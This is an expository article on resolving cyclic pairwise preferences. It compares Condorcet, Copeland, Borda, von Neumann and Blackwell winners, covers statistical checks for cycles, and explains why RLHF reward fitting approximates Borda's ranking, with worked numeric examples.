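# Choosing a winner when preferences form a cycle: von Neumann winners, maximal lotteries and their rivals

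## Pairwise majorities, cycles and the kinds of winner

When a group compares three options in pairs, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers one of the others to it. This cycle is called the Condorcet paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher who described it in the late eighteenth century. It is one of the oldest results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision.

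The problem now also arises outside elections. Web search engineers show users a mix of two rankings and observe which does better. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses this practice as its motivating case. Developers of language models pay people to pick the better of two responses. Both groups need a rule that turns a table of pairwise results into a target for learning. Several such rules exist, and they can give different answers when the majorities form a cycle.

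### Options and the two matrices

An option is anything being compared, such as a candidate in an election, a single response from a language model, or a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. A trained language model is a policy because it determines how likely each response is to each prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares two models by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first model's response to the second's, averaged over randomly drawn prompts and the responses each model gives.

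The preference matrix P contains these probabilities for all pairs. Its entry P(a,b), in row a and column b, is the probability that a random member of the population prefers a to b. Since each member prefers one or the other, P(b,a) = 1 − P(a,b), and by convention P(a,a) = 1/2. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 separate probabilities to find for n options, or three for three options and 4,950 for a hundred.

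As a running example, suppose 100 annotators, people hired to judge a model's output, each rank three responses to the same prompt.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A > B > C |
| 25 | B > C > A |
| 15 | C > A > B |
| 15 | C > B > A |

The first and third groups place A above B, so A beats B by 60 to 40. The first two groups place B above C, so B beats C by 70 to 30. Everyone outside the first group places C above A, so C beats A by 55 to 45. The preference matrix is:

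| P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The margin matrix M is often easier to work with. Its entries are M(a,b) = P(a,b) − P(b,a), or equivalently 2P(a,b) − 1. A positive entry means that the row option wins the majority contest, a negative entry means that it loses, and zero means that the two options tie.

| M | A | B | C |
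|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0 |

Each entry of the margin matrix is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, a property called skew-symmetry. Dudík and colleagues call this matrix the "preference matrix", so readers of the original papers may need to check which matrix is meant.

Neither matrix shows how preferences vary between people or how strong they are. An entry of 0.60 could come from 60 people who firmly prefer A and 40 who firmly prefer B, or from 100 people who would each choose A six times in ten. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an indifferent population and one split evenly between two passionate camps both produce an entry of one half. Most of the methods in their survey nevertheless take only the pairwise probabilities as input.

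### Condorcet winners, majority cycles and the Smith set

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by majority. Its row in the margin matrix is positive everywhere off the diagonal. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other. Some authors also use the term "weak Condorcet winner" for an option that may tie some contests but loses none.

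There may also be no Condorcet winner. In the running example, every row has one positive and one negative entry, since A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a majority cycle, a loop of options in which a majority prefers each to the next. The cycle is fragile, because if six of the 25 annotators who rank B > C > A swapped their last two places, A would beat C by 51 to 49 and become the Condorcet winner.

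Each annotator has a transitive ranking, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The majorities can still form a cycle because they consist of different people. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three links "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three would make the ranking itself a cycle. In the example, 85 annotators agree with two links each and the 15 who rank C > B > A agree with one, for a total of 185 agreements (60 + 70 + 55). A cycle needs more than 50 agreements on every link, or more than 150 in total, and 100 annotators with transitive rankings can produce up to 200. Since each voter agrees with at most two of the three links, the three majorities cannot all exceed two thirds.

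Dudík and colleagues make this point about populations of search users, and Munos and colleagues make it about human judgments of text. Psychologists have long studied whether individuals also have cyclic preferences, but the paradox does not depend on the answer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reviews evidence that most sets of votes in political elections have a Condorcet winner, though one becomes less likely as the number of options grows.

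The Smith set is the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it. It exists even when no single option beats all the others. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the set's only member. In the running example the Smith set is {A, B, C}, and it would stay the same if a fourth response were added and every annotator ranked it last.

The set always exists and is unique. Call a set dominating if each of its members beats every option outside it. The full list of options is dominating because there are no options outside it. Suppose there were two dominating sets and neither contained the other. Then the first would have a member x that the second lacks, and the second would have a member y that the first lacks. So x would beat y and y would beat x, which is impossible. Of any two dominating sets, one must therefore contain the other, so there is a smallest dominating set.

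However, membership in the Smith set is a weak recommendation. Suppose three voters have the rankings Y > Z > W > X, X > Y > Z > W and W > X > Y > Z. Majorities prefer W to X, X to Y, Y to Z and Z to W, so all four options belong to the set. This includes Z, even though all three voters prefer Y to Z. The Smith set removes options that lose to every member of the leading group, and another rule has to choose among those that remain.

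### Why a single score cannot hold a cycle

The best-known way of training a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses and fit a reward model, which assigns each response one numerical score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they began with. The fit generally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that P(a,b) = 1/(1 + exp(−η(r(a) − r(b)))), where r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two options and a larger η makes the vote more lopsided for the same difference in scores. Under this formula a majority prefers a to b exactly when r(a) is greater than r(b), so a cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy. In the running example, A beats B with odds of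 60 to 40, and B beats C with odds of 70 to 30. Odds multiply along a chain in the Bradley-Terry model, so A should beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or about 78 percent of the time, but the true figure is 45 percent. Other scoring formulas do not help, because a single score for each response cannot represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority preferences among responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle.

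### Lotteries and zero-sum games

The alternative to forcing the options into a ranking is to stop requiring one fixed winner. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, from which someone draws the option to use. The options with positive probability form its support. Choosing one option for certain is the special case in which the support has one member.

We can compare two lotteries, p and q, by drawing an option independently from each and letting a random member of the population choose between them. The expected margin of p over q is the sum of p(a) × q(b) × M(a,b) over all pairs, or pᵀMq. In the running example, a coin flip between A and B has an expected margin of ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × 0.40 = 0.15 against C, which is a win rate of 57.5 percent. Against A, the same coin flip has an expected margin of −0.10 and wins only 45 percent of the time. An opponent who knows this lottery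 can therefore beat it by choosing A, just as an opponent can beat any single option in the cycle.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how a better lottery avoids this. It is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who always makes the same move will lose every round to an opponent who notices. A player can instead use a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over moves. Picking each move with probability one third wins, loses and draws equally often on average against any move, for an average score of zero, so no opponent can gain from knowing this strategy.

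John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends the idea to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The highest average payoff that one player can guarantee equals the lowest average payoff that the other can limit them to. If the game is the same for both players, neither can have an advantage, so this common value is zero. Each player then has at least one mixed strategy that does not lose on average to any strategy the opponent plays.

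A preference matrix defines such a game. Two players each name an option, a random annotator chooses between the two, and the player whose option is chosen takes one point from the other. The expected payoff of a against b is M(a,b), and the game is the same for both players because M is skew-symmetric. Rock-paper-scissors is the case where every margin in the cycle equals 1. Therefore, for any population, with or without a cycle, some lottery wins at least half the time against every option.

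This reasoning depends on two conditions. The first is that people accept a random outcome. Brandl and colleagues concede that many would regard a lottery for the United States presidency as a failure of democracy. They consider randomisation far easier to defend for small, recurring decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next, and they note that the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time. Randomisation suits a language model, which already draws its responses from a probability distribution. The second condition is that a lottery's win rate is the average of the win rates of its options. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, question this for policies that people judge as a whole. A self-driving car that mixes a comfortable style with a fast one may be more popular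 than either style alone, which averaging rules out.

### Four winners and what separates them

Four rules cover most of what people have proposed as a target when no Condorcet winner exists.

- The Copeland winner is the option that wins the most pairwise majority contests.
- The Borda winner is the option with the highest average win rate against the other options.
- The von Neumann winner is a lottery that wins at least half the time, in expectation, against every option and every other lottery.
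- The Blackwell winner is a lottery whose vector of win rates on several criteria, such as comfort and speed, stays as close as possible to a chosen target set, whatever the opponent.

The third has two names because two fields arrived at it separately. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984. Dudík and colleagues introduced the term "von Neumann winner" in machine learning three decades later. Bhatia and colleagues built the Blackwell winner, the most recent of the four, as a generalisation of the von Neumann winner. The two are the same when there is one criterion and the target is to win at least half the time.

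If a Condorcet winner exists, the Copeland and von Neumann rules both select it, but the Borda rule may not. In the running example, Copeland leaves a three-way tie, Borda picks B, and the von Neumann winner mixes all three options, with most of the weight on A. The rules differ in five respects that matter when choosing between these answers.

All four rules always return a result, but Copeland and Borda can return ties, and a Blackwell winner may fall short of its target set if no lottery can reach it. Dudík and colleagues point out that adding identical copies of an option can change the Copeland or the Borda winner. This matters because options are rarely as distinct as candidates in an election. A language model, for example, can phrase one answer in many ways. If the people who supply the comparisons care about the result, they might gain by reporting a false preference or by not taking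 part.

The remaining two respects are the data a rule needs and the welfare it delivers. Comparisons cost money, and a rule that depends on who wins each contest needs many of them when the contests are close, because telling 51 percent from 49 takes far more votes than telling 70 from 30. Welfare here means people's average satisfaction with the outcome. Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, so 51 people with a faint preference outvote 49 with a strong one, and a rule that uses only the preference matrix can choose an option that gives lower welfare than another.

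## Checking whether the comparisons contain a cycle that matters

The rules for choosing a winner disagree mainly when there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others, so the first thing to check in a table of comparisons is whether one exists. Looking for cycles first can mislead, because some cycles involve only options that nobody would choose anyway, and others arise by chance in a small sample.

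### Starting at the top of the table

Each entry in the estimated margin matrix is one option's wins minus its losses against another, divided by the number of votes. A quick way to find the Condorcet winner, if one exists, is to compare the first option with the second, the winner with the third, and so on. Only the last option left can be a Condorcet winner, because every other option has failed to win a contest. Its row in the matrix shows whether it beats all the others. For a hundred options, this takes at most 198 look-ups, although there are 4,950 pairs.

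If the survivor fails, the next step is to find the Smith set. The search starts with the option that wins the most contests, which always belongs to the set. It then adds every option that beats or ties a member, and repeats this until none are left to add. Liu and colleagues proved that, when no pair ties, the options fall into a unique sequence of tiers. Each tier is either a single option or a cycle, and its members beat everything in the tiers below. The top tier is the Smith set.

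A missing Condorcet winner therefore always means a cycle at the top, but a cycle does not always mean a missing winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, here called R1 to R4:

| P | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| R2 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| R3 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| R4 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

R1 beats R2, R2 beats R3 and R3 beats R1, but R4 beats all three. Someone who needs only one response can pick R4 and ignore the cycle, which matters only if every response needs a score.

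If there are no ties, anyone who needs to rule out all cycles only has to check triples. Suppose the shortest cycle had four or more options and began with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a shorter cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle. Either way the original cycle was not the shortest, so whenever there is a cycle, there is also a cycle of three.

The size of the margins also matters. If every link in a top cycle is 51 to 49, whichever member you pick has a worst defeat within the cycle of two points. In the running example, A's worst result is 45 to 55, but C loses to B 30 to 70.

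### False cycles from too few votes

Suppose ten responses are equally good, so that every vote is a coin flip, and each pair receives an odd number of votes. A given response beats all nine others with probability 1/512, so the chance that any of the ten does so is 10/512, or about 2 percent. A table of pure noise will therefore lack a Condorcet winner about 98 percent of the time. On average, a quarter of its triples will be cycles, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cyclic.

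When the real differences are small, a sample can easily show a cycle that the population doesn't have. Suppose a population prefers A to B and B to C by 51 to 49, and A to C by 52 to 48. If a separate group of 101 people votes on each pair, the majorities form a cycle about 23 percent of the time, barely less than the 25 percent expected from coin flips. With 1,001 votes on each pair the figure is about 12 percent, and with 10,001 it is about one in two thousand.

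The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its closest contest. In the running example, C beats A by only 55 to 45. If the 100 annotators are a sample from a larger population, an evenly split population would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, 37 percent of the time. The sample therefore doesn't establish that the population's preferences form a cycle, even though B's win over C is beyond reasonable doubt.

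In a large table, some contests will look decisive by chance. The usual remedy is to give each entry a confidence interval wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be correct at once. Each contest then counts as a win, a loss or undecided. An option with nothing but wins is a Condorcet winner. If every option has at least one clear loss, there is no Condorcet winner. In any other case, the data are not yet enough to tell whether there is one. When the same annotators have voted on many pairs, their votes are not independent, and it is safer to resample the annotators by drawing them at random with replacement, rebuilding the table each time, and counting how often the same option beats all the others.

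Statisticians have also developed formal tests for circular structure. The classical test, which Kendall and Smith published in 1940, counts cyclic triples. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split a table of margins into two parts, one explained by differences between the options' scores and one that is circular. In the running example, the margins around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, which add up to 0.70. The circular part is a third of this, or about 0.23, on each link. The remainder equals the differences between scores of 0.03 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.10 for C. These scores are the row averages of the margin matrix, so they rank B first, as the Borda rule does.

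Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, built a test on this split. It finds the best-fitting scores, adds up the squared differences between the predicted and observed margins, weighting each by the number of votes, and compares the total with what noise alone would produce. In their simulations with a fixed number of options, it detected circular structure much more often than Kendall and Smith's test.

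A positive result does not establish a majority cycle, however, because the test checks whether additive scores explain the exact size of every margin. Suppose A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with the same odds. If the population follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, A beats C with odds of 9 to 1. The first two margins are 0.5 each, so additive scores predict a margin of 1.0 between A and C, but the true margin is 0.8. With enough votes, the test would reject this population even though it has no cycle, unless the analyst works with log odds. The test can also miss a real cycle, because it cannot detect anything when the data contain no closed loop of comparisons, as happens when every model is compared only with one baseline.

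### What theory predicts as responses are added

A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so it matters whether cycles become more likely as more responses are compared. Liu and colleagues proved that they do under the Luce model of ranking, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. In this model, every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on until every response is ranked. All annotators do this independently with the same weights. If all responses have equal weight, every ranking is equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture.

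Suppose there are m ≥ 3 annotators and n responses, and all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. The probability of a cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. It is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and the bounds.

The probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero more slowly. With n responses and m annotators, it shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. This is n^(−1/2) for three annotators, n^(−2/3) for five, and n^(−1) for any even number. Going from 25 responses to 100 therefore roughly halves the probability with three annotators and cuts it to about a quarter with four annotators. The probability still tends to zero even if a small enough minority of the annotators rank the responses however they like.

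These results assume a panel of fixed size, so they imply less about a large population. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks response i above response j is the weight of i divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A large enough population that follows the model, with unequal weights, will therefore have no cycle. The cycles appear because the number of responses, n, grows while the number of annotators, m, stays fixed. As more weights fall between the same bounds, more contests become nearly even, and a small panel decides these almost at random. The cycles are real if the annotators are the people whose preferences count, like the members of a committee. But if the annotators are a sample meant to represent millions of users, the cycles are artifacts of the small sample, and adding annotators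 would remove them for a given list of responses.

The other assumptions are also questionable. Annotators usually see two responses at a time and may be indifferent between them, rather than strictly ranking hundreds. The bounds on the weights imply that any given response's chance of being an annotator's favourite shrinks towards zero as the list grows, which rules out an answer that most people would pick from a list of any length.

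If everyone shares the same weights, there can be no lasting camps of people with different tastes. Such camps can produce a cycle in a population of any size. Shared weights also rule out some patterns of disagreement that prevent cycles. For example, if people differ only in how long they want an answer to be, and each prefers the response closer to their ideal length, then the response closest to the median person's ideal beats every other.

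### How often cycles occur in practice

Cycles are rare in elections, which have few candidates and many voters. Under the impartial culture model, 8.8 percent of elections with three candidates and a large electorate would have a cycle. Among 883 three-candidate contests drawn from 84 ranked-ballot elections of the Electoral Reform Society, a British organisation, only 0.7 percent had one. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains a single cycle, for a seat on the Minneapolis city council in 2021. An older survey of 265 elections found cycles in 9.4 percent, but researchers are more likely to write about an election that has one.

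Many cycles may be due to chance. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17 percent of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1 percent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. Sampling noise would produce this pattern, although large polls may also differ from small ones in other ways. Even in a large election, one of the majorities in a cycle can be very narrow. In a 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat, one of the three was 11,370 to 11,322.

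The evidence from web search is less reassuring. Dudík and colleagues drew random subsets from 136 rankers (functions for ordering search results) and compared them using simulated clicks. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. The cycles at the top seem to have been small, because in over a million tables the von Neumann winner nearly always gave weight to just one ranker or three, and never to more than five. How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on how the simulated users behave. Dudík and colleagues modelled people looking for general information on a broad topic, whereas the experiment they were replicating had used an idealised reader who examines every result.

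Developers of language models often replace human annotators with another language model, called a judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's preferences form cycles. They tested four sets of three models. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a public test set, the judge compared every pair of responses within a set, in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were cyclic for 4.0 to 8.5 percent of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent for every set, close to the 25 percent expected from coin flips. Both judges are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

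When Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts to compute overall win rates between 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the cycles disappeared. The same data can therefore contain many cycles among individual responses but none among policies, so a developer needs to check the kind of option they intend to choose between. Even without cycles, the overall win rates did not fit a single set of scores, and the ranking of the models changed with the baseline used for comparison.

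None of these rates applies to human annotators of model outputs, and many preference datasets cannot be used to estimate a rate for them. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle among responses. Measuring how often cycles occur requires at least three responses to the same prompt, votes on every pair, and enough voters per pair to rule out noise.

### Where a real cycle comes from

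A cycle that remains after the statistical checks may come from disagreement between people, from several criteria combined into one verdict, or from an inconsistent judge. The cause affects how a developer should respond.

Disagreement between people produced the cycle in the running example, and more votes will not remove a cycle of this kind. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) finds an example of deep disagreement in human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. The paper's statistical model divided the votes into three orderings. The largest, with 59 percent of the weight, ranked children and pregnant women high on the list of people to save. Another, with 26 percent, ranked law-abiding and high-status people above them, and the third,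 with 15 percent, followed neither pattern. Such a split can produce a majority cycle but does not guarantee one. Disagreement can be identified as the cause by checking whether individual annotators are consistent when they judge all three pairs themselves.

A single person can also produce a cycle by comparing responses on several criteria. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z on accuracy; Y, Z, X on clarity; and Z, X, Y on brevity. Someone who prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The criteria play the same role as voters. The cycle arises because the person combines the criteria separately for each pair. An annotator who gave each response a single score, such as a fixed weighted sum of its marks, could not produce a cycle.

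*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applied this idea to test results for language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and found at least one cycle among models in 51 of the subjects. Because it tried every combination of three measures out of six, the result shows that cycles are easy to find by searching, but not what share of comparisons they affect.

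Asking about each criterion separately helps to some extent. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated several responses to each of 100 prompts and had the language model Qwen3-14B compare them in pairs. Each prompt came with a checklist of things a good response should do. In one condition the judge gave one verdict per pair based on the whole checklist, and in the other it gave a separate verdict on each item.

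Zhang and colleagues counted prompts with any cycle separately from prompts with no Condorcet winner, because a cycle may involve only weak responses. Both kinds of prompt were less common when the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, but neither disappeared, and cycles were frequent in both conditions when there were enough responses per prompt. The figures for separate verdicts are averages over individual criteria, so they show only that the judge was more consistent about one criterion at a time. Combining the verdicts could still produce a cycle.

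Cycles that remain within a single criterion suggest a fault in the judge itself. One known fault is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that it contributed substantially to the cycles but did not account for all of them. *ELSPR* (2025), a paper on cleaning the training data of judge models, reports that rewording the instructions brought only limited improvement in earlier work, which tried six prompt templates.

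Chawla and colleagues tested whether random noise could explain the rest. They had seven language models compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, with varied wording and in both orders. For each model and task, they ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a rising curve that turned the gap between two items into a win probability. They used the curve to generate 1,000 artificial datasets, each with as many votes as the real one. In nearly all cases the real data were more inconsistent than the artificial data, and this held when they fixed the wording and the order.

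Their measure of inconsistency doesn't require a majority cycle. It counts a violation whenever A beats C less often than A beats B or B beats C. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 60 percent of the time, but A beats C only 55 percent of the time, that is a violation without a cycle. The excess over noise was also often small. With wording and order fixed, it ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.09 on the probability scale, depending on the model and the task.

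Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may mix several orderings, each consistent, much as an electorate's votes do. In most cases, a statistical model with several orderings predicted held-out answers at least as well as one with a single ordering. They acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look the same. Two of their tasks had correct answers, so the inconsistency there was clearly error. When one model compared the populations of 50 American cities, it sometimes ranked Denver, the 19th largest, third and sometimes 41st. A von Neumann winner would spread probability over such a cycle and preserve the mistake, so the appropriate remedy is a better judge. A developer can check for such errors by repeating comparisons with the order of the options swapped and by including questions whose answers are known.

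## Picking a single option: Copeland, Borda and rules that drop the weakest defeat

Choosing any single option from a top cycle overrules at least one majority. The main rules differ in which majority they overrule, and they produce three different results on the running example.

| Rule | What it compares | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Contests won | 1 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
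| Borda | Average win rate | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% | B |
| Minimax | Margin of the worst defeat | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Place in the final ranking | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | A |

### Copeland: counting wins

Copeland's rule gives an option one point for every majority contest it wins and half a point for every tie, then picks the option with the most points. The American mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed it in 1951, though the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull had described a version in 1299. In the running example each option wins one contest, so they tie with one point each.

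Some option always has the highest total, so the rule returns at least one winner. With n options, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 points and no other option can have more than n − 2. If there is no Condorcet winner, the choice still comes from the Smith set. If that set has s members, each of them beats all n − s options outside it and so has at least n − s points. An outside option can score points only against other outside options, so it has at most n − s − 1.

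The rule also never picks an option that every voter ranks below some other option. If every voter prefers Y to Z, then anyone who prefers Z to a third option also prefers Y to that option. Y therefore does at least as well as Z against every other option, and it also beats Z. The Smith set can contain options like Z, so choosing from it is not enough to rule them out.

Copeland's main weakness is that it often produces a tie. Suppose there are no tied contests and no Condorcet winner. With three options, each option has one point. With four options, there are six contests and therefore six points. No option can have three points, because it would then be a Condorcet winner, so at least two options have two points and tie for first place. A single Copeland winner is possible only with five or more options.

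The rule also ignores the size of each majority. C gets as much credit for beating A by 55 to 45 as B gets for beating C by 70 to 30. When a contest is nearly even, one annotator can change the outcome.

### Borda: averaging win rates

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval officer, promoted his rule in the 1780s. On a ballot with n options, the top option receives n − 1 points, the next n − 2, and so on down to zero. In the running example, the 100 annotators give A 105 points, B 110 and C 85.

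The preference matrix alone is enough to get the same result. An option's points on one ballot equal the number of options ranked below it, so its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all ballots. Dividing that total by the 100 annotators gives the sum of its win rates: 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 for A, 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.10 for B, and 0.55 + 0.30 = 0.85 for C. B comes first because of its large win over C, even though A beats B by 60 to 40.

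### Why standard RLHF aims at a Borda winner

Under ideal conditions, the Bradley-Terry fit behind a reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

Suppose that the developer knows the whole preference matrix, compares every pair equally often, and can give each response any score. With the sharpness η set to 1, the model predicts that a beats b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The proof has four steps.

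1. The fit chooses the scores that minimise the loss −Σ P(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to results that are common in the data.
2. If r(a) rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate of Σ [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a,b)], summed over every other response b. Each bracket is a's predicted win rate against b minus its actual win rate.
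3. At the minimum this rate is zero for every response. The predicted win rates of a therefore add up to the same total as its actual win rates, which is its Borda score.
4. Now add 1/2 to both totals, to represent a compared with itself. The predicted total becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(b)) over all responses. This is the same function for every response, and it rises with t. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

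On the running example, the fitted scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. They predict that A beats B 48 percent of the time and C 57 percent of the time, while the true figures are 60 and 45 percent. Both pairs add up to 105, as the third step requires, but the fit reverses two of the three majorities, whereas the ranking A, B, C would reverse only one.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that a language model trained to maximise these scores without a KL penalty always gives the response with the highest Borda score. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and τ is 0.1, the trained model gives B about 65 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 2 percent. If τ is 0.01, it gives B 99.9 percent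 of the time, even though B leads A by only 110 points to 105.

In real training, developers rarely compare all pairs equally often. Halpern and colleagues define the Borda score more generally as a response's win rate against a randomly drawn comparison response, so the winner depends on how developers draw those responses. In the running example, if B made up half of the draws and A and C a quarter each, A would score 53.75 percent and B 52.5 percent, counting a response drawn against itself as a tie. A would then rank first even though nobody's preferences had changed.

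A real reward model also cannot score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda result depends on unrestricted reward functions, and that a reward that is linear in fixed features of the responses cannot in general reproduce Borda's ranking. Such a model can even score one response below another when every annotator prefers the first. Standard RLHF therefore approximates Borda's ranking but does not always reproduce it.

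### When Borda overrules a Condorcet winner

Borda's rule can reject an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a colour.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | Red > Green > Blue |
| 3 | Blue > Red > Green |

Blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is even the first choice of a majority. But Borda picks red, because red's 5 to 0 win over green brings its total to 7 individual wins (5 + 2), against 6 for blue (3 + 3) and 2 for green.

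Green changes the Borda winner even though it is not a serious contender. If the five people choose only between red and blue, Borda picks blue by 3 to 2. Adding green, which all five rank below red, gives red five more wins and blue only three, so red finishes ahead by 7 to 6 although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

Elo ratings, which began in chess and now also rank language models, use a version of the Bradley-Terry formula and share this weakness. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, describe a pentathlon in which one contestant beats each of two rivals in most events, but Elo gives the contestant the same rating as one of those rivals.

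The developer can remove the problem by replacing the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already do this, treating the minority votes as noise. Every entry of the preference matrix is then 0 or 1, so an option's win rates add up to the number of contests it wins. The same four-step proof now yields Copeland's ranking, a result proved by Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. In the colour example, blue has two wins, red one and green none, so blue receives the highest score. In the running example, all three scores are equal.

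With such labels, if an option wins every contest, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that the loss has a minimum and leaves the order unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues also use the result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is already 0 or 1, and if one response won all its recorded comparisons, ordinary RLHF finds it. That response may not be the population's Condorcet winner. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, an option's expected number of wins is the sum of its true win rates, which is its Borda score. In the colour example, three such labels put red first 40 percent of the time, put blue first 36 percent and form a cycle the other 24 percent. Single labels therefore give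 a noisy estimate of the population's Borda ranking, and finding the majority preference on each pair takes several annotators.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) changes the loss function instead of the labels. Its "soft Copeland" loss levels off when the gap between two scores is large, so a decisive win counts for little more than a narrow one. The paper's theorems cover the direction of the fitted gap for a single pair and the counting of wins among scores already learned, but they do not establish that training on a cycle produces Copeland's ranking. Under this loss, the benefit of ordering a pair correctly is still proportional to the size of the majority, which Copeland's rule ignores.

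### The case for Borda

A defender of Borda could argue that red is the better choice in the colour example, because everyone ranks it first or second while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. This may suit a language model that has to give many users the same answer.

The argument is strongest if the two people who put blue last really dislike it. Suppose the three supporters of blue rate blue 10 out of 10, red 9 and green 0, and the two supporters of red rate red 10, green 5 and blue 0. Red then averages 9.4 and blue 6. But the same rankings fit other ratings. If the supporters of blue rate blue 10, red 1 and green 0, and the supporters of red rate red 10, green 9 and blue 8, then blue averages 9.2 and red only 4.6. Borda's rule treats a ranking of green between red and blue as a sign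 of a strong preference, which may be wrong.

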